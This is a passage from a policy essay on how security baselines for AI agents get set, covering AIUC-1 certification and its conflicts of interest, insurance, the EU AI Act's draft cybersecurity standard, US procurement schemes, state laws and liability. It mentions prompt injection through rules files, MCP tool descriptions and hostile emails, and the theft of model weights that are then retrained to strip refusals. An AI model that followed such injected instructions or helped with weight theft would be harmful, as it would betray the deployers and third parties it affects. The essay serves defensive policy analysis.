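Accountants already issue extended reports, known as "SOC 2+", that add criteria from other organisations. This form would give the bank more assurance, because a licensed professional would vouch for everything in the report, but it would be harder to produce. AICPA's rules require measurable criteria, and "Prevent out-of-scope outputs" becomes measurable only after someone defines the agent's scope and an acceptable rate of failure. The accountant would also have to judge whether AIUC's attacks were good enough.

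Two documents would be simpler, and purchasing managers might not notice the difference. That is a concern if they assume the accountant has checked the attack results. The bank should read the opinion itself to see whether it mentions AIUC-1's requirements.

Either way, each partner gets something it lacks. AIUC gets a link to a report that buyers already request, much as AICPA once put its own neglected criteria into a format that buyers knew. AICPA gets tests that use live attacks on AI agents in early 2027, well before its proposed SOC 2 criteria would apply. The partnership also makes auditors newly dependent on AIUC, which decides which firms may do AIUC-1 work. A firm that earns a lot from this work has a reason not to dispute a client or a test with AIUC.

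### A private standard can lag too

AIUC revises its requirements every quarter, far faster than ISO or NIST. Coding agents are a good test of whether those revisions keep up. By July 2026, AIUC-1 had one requirement to keep passwords and other secrets out of prompts, logs and generated code, and another to make generated code secure. Both seem to have been added earlier that year, since an earlier count by Aguardic, a compliance software vendor, listed seven requirements for data and privacy and nine for security, one fewer in each domain than the July release contains.

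| Starting event | Date | Months until AIUC's July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers measure security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot | August 2021 | 59 |
| GitHub sells Copilot to the public | June 2022 | 49 |
| Pillar Security attacks two popular coding assistants through a rules file | March 2025 | 16 |
| Invariant Labs describes the attack through MCP tool descriptions | April 2025 | 15 |

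The 2021 study, by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks. AIUC did not exist then, so it isn't responsible for most of the 59 months, but buyers still had to wait that long for a certificate that covered the problem. If AIUC made the additions soon after the January version instead of in July, each figure falls by up to six months.

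The same release mentions the attacks of March and April 2025 more directly. AIUC suggests scanning an agent's rules files for prompt injection and watching MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval. NIST's draft on attacks against agents appeared four months after the release, in November. But AIUC lists both measures as optional ("may"), so a certified vendor can ignore them. Watching for later changes would also miss a tool whose description contained a hostile instruction from the start.

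AIUC revises its standard often, but some of the text is still out of date. Its example of a list of attacks is the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST replaced in March 2025. Frequent revisions also make certificates harder to compare. If one coding agent was tested under the January version of AIUC-1 and another under the July version, both may be certified, but only the second had to meet the new requirements on code. Buyers therefore need to ask for the release date of the version used, as well as the certificate.

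### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money from each certificate gains if most applicants can pass the test. If it also sells insurance, it gains from requirements that make insurance seem more necessary. In three of its requirements, AIUC asks vendors to plan for failures with help "as needed" from outsiders, including insurers, which is sensible advice that AIUC also has an interest in giving.

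Zeltser notes that credit ratings are the closest precedent. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors rely on the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds could take their business to the agency with the most generous method. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies collected their fees when they issued the ratings, and investors bore most of the losses.

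AIUC has an advantage for now, because a vendor that dislikes its test can't get an AIUC-1 certificate from anyone else. That advantage would weaken if several insurers offered rival certificates and vendors could shop among them.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in the adoption of outside assurance, though its statement of interest doesn't mention insurance. It recommended that banks remain free to use other frameworks and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This could happen if AIUC-1 succeeded. AIUC also proposed telling banks that a vendor's certificate doesn't by itself show that an agent is properly set up in the bank's own systems. The advice is sound, but it makes the certificate less valuable as a baseline, because a bank that follows it still has to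 do much of its own review.

### How much of the loss does AIUC carry?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent fails. Rating agencies had no comparable stake. The argument has a long-standing precedent in the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, which inspected the boilers it insured and could have to pay a claim if an inspector missed a crack.

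The strength of the reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. Suppose that passing a careless vendor earns AIUC $50,000 a year in profit and adds $400,000 a year to the expected losses from that vendor's agent. AIUC bears only part of this, because some certified vendors won't buy its insurance and other insurers may carry a share of the policies. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Chance that the vendor buys the insurance | Share of insured losses AIUC keeps | AIUC's expected yearly loss | Does leniency pay? |
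|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $400,000 | No |
| 50% | 50% | $100,000 | No |
| 100% | 10% | $40,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 20% | $40,000 | Yes |

AIUC could make its reply much more convincing by publishing the two percentages. Its size already limits how much risk it can keep. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that the company has raised $40 million on the premise that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. Even if AIUC had spent none of that money, it could not cover a $200 million claim from its own funds. Other insurers would have to cover most of the loss, or the victims would not be fully compensated.

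Those other insurers could be a useful check on AIUC's tests, because they have to decide whether to risk their own money on the results. They might examine the tests more closely than a purchasing manager would. But they can also protect themselves with low policy limits and exclusions, which cost them less than better testing and don't help the bank.

Bearing losses doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The insurer AIG sold protection on many of the mortgage securities that the rating agencies had misjudged. It misjudged them too, even though it stood to lose enormous sums if they failed, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008. Its losses came all at once because the securities depended on the same housing market. AI agents have a similar weakness, since many use the same few models. Boilers tended to explode one at a time, and nobody was looking for new ways to make them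 explode, but a new attack on one AI model could work against hundreds of certified products in the same week.

### What cyber insurance has enforced

Insurers' power over vendors comes largely from buyers who demand proof of cover, because a vendor can sell an uninsured agent to any bank that will sign the contract. Neely's claim that an uninsurable agent is "an undeployable one" would be true only if somebody required the insurance.

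Multi-factor login is the best example of insurers enforcing a particular control. It requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised their prices, and many refused or restricted cover for applicants who did not use multi-factor login for remote access and administrators' accounts. This gave companies that had ignored their security staff for years a financial reason to follow their advice.

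Enforcement relied heavily on applicants' own statements. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication. After the company suffered a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and alleged in court that it used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy that August. The case may deter other applicants from making false statements, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

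Research on cyber insurance has mostly been discouraging. In 2017 Daniel Woods and colleagues examined 24 application forms from British and American insurers, because insurers usually assessed an applicant's security through these self-completed questionnaires. In 2020 Woods and Tyler Moore asked whether insurance had a future in governing cybersecurity, and identified market pressures that limit what insurers can achieve. For example, an insurer that asks for more evidence than its competitors may lose the customer. Both papers predate insurers' strictest demands for multi-factor login, so they probably understate what insurers will do after heavy losses. They may be a better guide to years with smaller losses, and by 2023 competition was pushing cyber insurance prices down again.

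Multi-factor login also suited insurers unusually well, because they could ask about it in one line and had plenty of claims that began with a stolen password. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, and insurers have little claims history to help them learn which precautions work. AIUC's test attacks partly substitute for that history, but they cost much more than a question on a form. In another invented example, a test costs $30,000 a year and halves a 4% yearly chance of a claim. If the claim would be $1 million, the test prevents $20,000 of expected losses a year and isn't worth the money to the insurer. If the claim would be $5 million, the test prevents $100,000 and is well worth it. Insurers therefore have a reason to require serious testing for agents that can do expensive damage, and much less reason to require it for other agents.

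### Exclusions and new cover

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. An exclusion can create demand for a certificate, though it doesn't make an agent any safer. If the bank's contract requires its vendor to be insured for the agent's mistakes, and the vendor's ordinary policy excludes them, the vendor must find a specialist insurer and pass whatever test that insurer sets.

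Other insurers are adding AI cover. Armilla, a start-up, began selling insurance against AI failures with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC extended its intellectual property policy in September, as part of a wider programme announced in June. "Affirmative" cover means that the policy explicitly states that it applies to AI, so the customer doesn't have to argue about it after a loss. The type of policy matters, because insurance for a copyright dispute would not help a bank whose agent had sent refunds to the wrong people.

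Insurers also don't need AIUC-1 to decide whom to cover. Counterpart, for example, uses its own data. If every insurer builds its own assessment, vendors will face another set of questionnaires with no common baseline. If insurers add AI to ordinary policies without asking for attack tests, vendors will have less reason to pay for AIUC's tests. AIUC-1 would gain most if exclusions became common, buyers still demanded cover, and other insurers accepted its certificate instead of running their own tests.

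## When do law and government purchasing set the baseline instead?

Buyers and their insurers pay for security that saves them money. When a failure would mostly hurt people outside the contract, neither has much reason to demand protection against it, so a law may have to require it. A government can also set a baseline as a customer by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. Both methods have worked for ordinary software, usually after years of delay, but neither has yet produced a security baseline for AI with routine outside checks.

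### Losses that fall on other people

In this invented example, a control costs a bank $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. The failure would cost the bank $1 million and other people $50 million. The control saves the bank an expected $10,000 a year, so the bank won't pay for it. But it saves the bank and other people an expected $510,000 a year in total, about five times its cost.

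| Whose losses count | Loss if the failure happens | Yearly value of the control | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Those of ten such banks, all customers of one vendor | $10 million | $100,000 | Just breaks even |
| The bank's and other people's | $51 million | $510,000 | Yes |

Buyers can sometimes solve the problem in the middle row by themselves. Each of the ten banks would like the other nine to pay, but if all ten require the same certificate, the vendor buys the control once and spreads the cost over its prices. A common certificate doesn't address the $50 million loss, because the people who would bear it aren't customers and have no contract to refuse.

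Prompt injection against the refund agent mostly harms the bank, which loses the money and so has a good reason to demand caps and attack tests. If someone steals a copy of the weights of the model behind the agent, however, the agent keeps working and the bank may never hear about the theft. The thief can retrain the copy to remove its refusals, then use it for fraud or to break into other companies' networks, with no developer watching. The bank might be one of the victims, but probably a minor one.

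The developer has more at stake because its weights are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. It will spend money to protect that value, but apart from its reputation and the chance of a lawsuit, it has much less reason to spend more to protect strangers. The gap between what it spends and what would protect them could be large, since defending against the best-equipped thieves is very expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. They thought the highest level, against the most capable governments, was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies. Commercial customers such as banks are unlikely to require that level of security from their suppliers.

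The case for legal protection of weights is strongest for the few models that are well ahead of those anyone can download. Stealing a model adds little danger if one about as capable is already available to download, so this argument doesn't justify strict rules for every model.

### How the EU turns a duty into a standard

The EU's AI Act requires sellers of high-risk AI systems to secure them, even if no buyer asks. The European Commission's *Article 15* states that these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, results or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a system that scores the same bank's customers for loans would be.

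Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't define how resilient a system has to be. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the article and try to connect its legal terms to machine learning research. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators left such duties abstract on purpose. European product legislation has long set the essential requirements and left the detail to voluntary standards written by industry experts.

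For AI, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their experts draft it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the finished text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a system conforms to that standard, authorities must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers.

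If the loan-scoring vendor follows a harmonised standard on cybersecurity, an authority that wants to penalise it for weak security has to show that the system falls short despite following it. A vendor that ignores the standard can still sell, but it has to make its own case that its system is resilient enough, which a start-up would probably find harder than following the standard. A voluntary standard can therefore become close to mandatory. If no suitable standard is available, *Article 41* allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications".

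The Act requires only an internal check by the vendor for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including loan scoring. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. The bank could therefore receive a legally valid declaration of conformity that nobody outside the vendor has examined. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover give the vendor a reason to be honest, and authorities can demand its documents later. But the law alone gives the bank no security assurance before it buys. To get that, the bank itself would have to demand an independent assessment against the standard.

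### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

The standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity duty, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC organise it around five threats: poisoned data, poisoned model components, manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, the draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain an attack. Later clauses cover adversarial testing, red-teaming and acceptance criteria, which would help an assessor more than a list of policies.

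The draft's definition of indirect prompt injection fits the bank's hostile email exactly. However, its clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, against about 11 pages on the other five threats. That balance may suit a loan-scoring system that reads income figures, but the coverage of generative AI looks thin for an agent that reads letters.

A vendor may also replace a measure that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another if it justifies the change in its technical documentation. This is sensible in a field where methods change quickly, and it keeps the standard from requiring a defence that doesn't work. But two vendors could then follow the standard and have quite different protections.

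The draft may largely exclude the theft of model weights. It covers attacks that extract a model by studying its answers, but it leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards, and copying the weights file from a badly protected server is ordinary data theft.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission requests standards for high-risk AI | May 2023 |
| Work on prEN 18282 begins | 2 October 2024 |
| First deadline for the requested standards | April 2025 (missed) |
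| Extended deadline | August 2025 (missed) |
| Draft due to reach public enquiry | 27 August 2025 |
| Draft reaches public enquiry | 7 May 2026 |
| German public comment period ends | 15 July 2026 |
| Forecast publication date, as of June 2026 | 12 January 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC started work on the draft more than 16 months after the Commission's request, and the draft then reached its enquiry more than eight months late. The slow start added about twice as much delay as the missed enquiry date.

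In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to catch up by deciding to skip the final vote on AI standards that pass their enquiry and to deal with the comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but if a country finds a serious gap in the cybersecurity draft, the gap may still be in the first edition.

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on how AI providers manage quality, had been finished and referenced by late October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the cybersecurity standard as under development.

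EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its reference in the Official Journal. If prEN 18282 takes as long, vendors will get the presumption of conformity around May 2027. One earlier case is weak evidence for a forecast, and the technical defences in prEN 18282 could well be more contentious than the quality management in EN 18286.

### The law that waited for its standards

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. With most of the standards missing, the EU postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

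| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as loan scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the official text on EUR-Lex, legislators blame the delay on late standards, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Late standards usually inconvenience companies that want to prove compliance, but here they also helped to postpone the legal duty.

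The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of standards and other support, but legislators chose fixed dates. Tying the dates to readiness would have spared vendors from a duty with no agreed way to show compliance, but it would also have rewarded companies that dislike the law for slowing down the committee. With fixed dates, a company that delays the standard may only make its own compliance harder. However, vendors could face the duty in December 2027 with little time to study the standard, or none if it is late again.

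Some systems will be exempt for longer. If the loan-scoring vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The rule gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, though few AI vendors can go years without changing a product.

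EU law addresses stolen weights more directly in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, but as of October it had not requested a harmonised standard for such models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which they can use to help demonstrate compliance but which doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

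### The American government as a customer

A government can require proof of security from the companies it buys software from without regulating anyone else. Unlike a bank, it also has a reason to care about outsiders, because a defence department that buys from a careless AI company may later face an enemy using that company's stolen model.

For example, under FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, a company that wants to sell to federal agencies implements a set of controls from NIST's catalogue, and an accredited assessor tests them. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies a similar process to defence contractors' own networks. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally must meet 110 requirements from another NIST document,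 SP 800-171.

| Stage | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the programme | December 2011 | 2019 |
| First version | June 2012 | January 2020 |
| Requirement begins to bind | June 2014, for cloud services already in use | November 2025, mostly through self-assessment |
| Outside assessment | From the start | From November 2026 for many contracts, under the rule's schedule |
| Later milestone | Congress writes it into law in December 2022 | Full application due in November 2028 |
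| Announcement to binding requirement | 2.5 years | About 6 years |

FedRAMP's shorter interval is slightly misleading, because a purchasing rule binds vendors only if purchasing staff follow it. In December 2019, more than five years after the deadline, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme. One of them was using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised.

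CMMC took longer partly because the Defense Department redesigned it in 2021, after complaints about its complexity and its cost to small businesses, and then had to write new rules. Contractors had to implement the underlying requirements, in SP 800-171, by the end of 2017, nearly nine years before the start of widespread outside assessment. In the meantime, most only reported their own compliance.

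The case of the contractor MORSECORP shows why the department wanted outsiders to check contractors' security. The company reported a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant it hired later calculated minus 142, but the company didn't correct its report for almost a year. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. A private buyer that received false answers to a questionnaire would have had to sue at its own expense.

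None of these requirements deals specifically with attacks on AI models. Congress addressed such attacks in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to put the requirements into contracts. The department must build on existing schemes such as CMMC, and it had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026.

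No contracting rule under section 1513 appears to have come out by early December 2026. Counting from the act, a rule would bind suppliers in mid-2028 if it took as long as FedRAMP did, or in late 2031 if it took as long as CMMC. Reusing CMMC should shorten the wait because its assessors and contract clauses already exist, but assessors who can check a contractor's passwords and networks may not know how to test whether the contractor's model resists hostile instructions.

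### State laws, and the text an auditor would use

Three American states have imposed more requirements on the largest AI developers than Congress has. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not cover a start-up that sells a refund agent, but they could cover the company whose model the start-up uses.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Independent audit |
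|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

These laws address harm that buyers have little reason to consider. California, for example, requires developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but the description is only the developer's own account. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits could make a real difference if they are good.

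An auditor needs a text to audit against, and none of the candidates fits well.

| Text | In its favour | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own published framework | It exists and describes that company's risks | The developer decides how strict it is |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiers already use it | It covers how a company manages AI, with little on protecting weights from a determined thief |
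| RAND's security levels | They were written for weights | They come from a research report, with no certification scheme |
| prEN 18282 | It includes testing and acceptance criteria | It is unfinished and leaves ordinary theft to other standards |

NIST's control overlays for AI might eventually be a better choice than any of these, but NIST hasn't published a full draft of one yet. In the first years, auditors will probably rely mainly on developers' own frameworks. As with SOC 2, a developer that promises little could then pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The audits would still catch developers that don't follow their published frameworks, and readers could compare what each developer promises.

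The Illinois audits may also increase demand for audits indirectly, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did for accountants' reports. Buyers who know that a large developer has an annual audit may ask to see it, and then ask smaller vendors for something similar, even though no law requires it.

### How a private rule gains legal force

Legislators can act without waiting for a formal standard. For example, PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, began as a private requirement and gradually gained legal force.

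At first, enforcement of the card security rules depended entirely on contracts. Visa normally has no contract with a shop that accepts its cards, but it has one with the shop's bank. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop that broke the rules, Visa can charge the bank, and the bank can recover the money under its own contract with the shop. The shop accepts these terms because it can't take cards without them.

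State legislators then used the standard in several ways. In 2007 Minnesota turned one of the standard's rules into law by forbidding businesses to keep certain card data, such as security codes, after a transaction. It also made businesses that broke this rule pay the banks' costs after a breach. Nevada went further and required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS from January 2010, about five years after the standard came out. Washington State made careless businesses liable for the cost of replacing cards, but exempted those that had passed a PCI DSS assessment in the previous year.

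A legislature could do the same for AI agents by requiring a private certificate or by giving certified vendors some protection from lawsuits. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a similar defence against data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework or a comparable one. NIST's framework has no pass mark, so what counts as substantial compliance will be open to dispute.

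### When common practice is not enough

Courts can also set a baseline, one case at a time. A company sued for negligence often argues that it followed common practice in its industry. Judges take this argument seriously because common practice is good evidence of what is affordable and possible, but they don't have to accept it as a defense.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, though receivers were cheap and reliable and the danger was obvious. The owner could say that most tug companies didn't supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and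 available devices".

A vendor of refund agents could be in a similar position. Even if most vendors rely on a SOC 2 report and don't cap refunds, a judge could still find a vendor careless for leaving out a cap, because one is cheap and easy to add. A certificate would help the vendor's defence but wouldn't decide the case.

Hand later put the test into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

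B < P × L

In the earlier example, the control costs $100,000 (B) and lowers P by one percentage point. If the court counts everyone's losses, L is $51 million, so the benefit is $510,000 and the vendor should have bought the control. If courts always reached this result, vendors would have a reason to protect outsiders even without regulation.

Courts are unlikely to set the security baseline reliably for stolen model weights. A victim of fraud would have to find out that the criminal used a stolen model, identify the model, and prove that better security would have stopped the theft. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money. A judgment comes years after the harm, and until then vendors have to guess what a judge will consider reasonable.

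### Cost, capture and outdated rules

Mandatory rules can cost more than they save. Requiring the $100,000 control by law at 1,000 vendors would cost $100 million a year. Suppose a failure at any of them would cost its buyers $1 million, but only 100 could also cause the $50 million of harm to outsiders. The control would then be worth $51 million at those 100 vendors and $9 million at the other 900, for a total of $60 million, which is $40 million less than the requirement would cost. A law covering only the 100 would cost $10 million and save $51 million.

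This argument is better support for aiming laws at particular uses or at the largest developers, as the EU and the states have done, than for having no such laws. But even a well-aimed rule can be hard on small companies. The Defense Department estimated that an outside CMMC assessment at the 110-requirement level would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years, on top of the security work. Some small suppliers may decide that government contracts aren't worth the expense.

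Critics also worry that companies will write the rules they have to follow. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the European committee on AI standards. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, later received a complaint about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

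Attempts to speed up the work may make this problem worse. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Such groups can finish a text quickly, but they would be even harder to join for a union or consumer group that could not afford to attend regularly.

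Companies also write much of what goes into private certificates, usually with less outside scrutiny. A European standard at least goes through a public enquiry and a review by the Commission. Concern that companies will capture the standards process is therefore a reason to publish who drafts the standards and to pay for independent experts, rather than to prefer a certificate whose owner also sells it.

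Legal rules can also preserve old advice. NIST replaced the second revision of SP 800-171 with a third in May 2024. When CMMC began to appear in contracts 18 months later, contractors still had to meet the second revision because the Defense Department had fixed that version in its rules. Nevada avoided this problem by requiring the current version of PCI DSS, but this lets a private council change the state's legal requirements without a legislative vote. As a compromise, the EU keeps the broad duty in law and lets standards bodies revise the details, with the Commission checking each text, but this works only if those bodies produce the revisions.

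### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. The private regulators would write detailed rules, develop tests and compete to meet the government's goals at the lowest cost to their clients. The government would supervise them and could take away the licence of one that failed.

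The proposal combines some advantages of both routes. A private regulator could update its tests as quickly as a certification company does, and a vendor couldn't avoid regulation just because its customers didn't ask for it. The danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator, as some vendors choose lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this, so the scheme depends on officials being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one.

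For prompt injection, officials could probably attack a sample of each regulator's clients, compare how often the attacks succeed, and repeat the tests every few months.

Regulators are much harder to judge by results when the harm is the theft of model weights. Suppose two regulators have 20 clients each. Each of the careful regulator's clients has a 1% chance of a theft every year, and each of the lax regulator's clients has a 2% chance. Over five years, there is a 63% chance that the careful regulator's clients suffer at least one theft and a 13% chance that the lax regulator's clients suffer none. A government that judged the regulators by these records could punish the wrong one, even if developers noticed every theft. Officials would instead have to inspect the clients' defences or hire people to try to break in, and they would need their own view of what good protection looks like.
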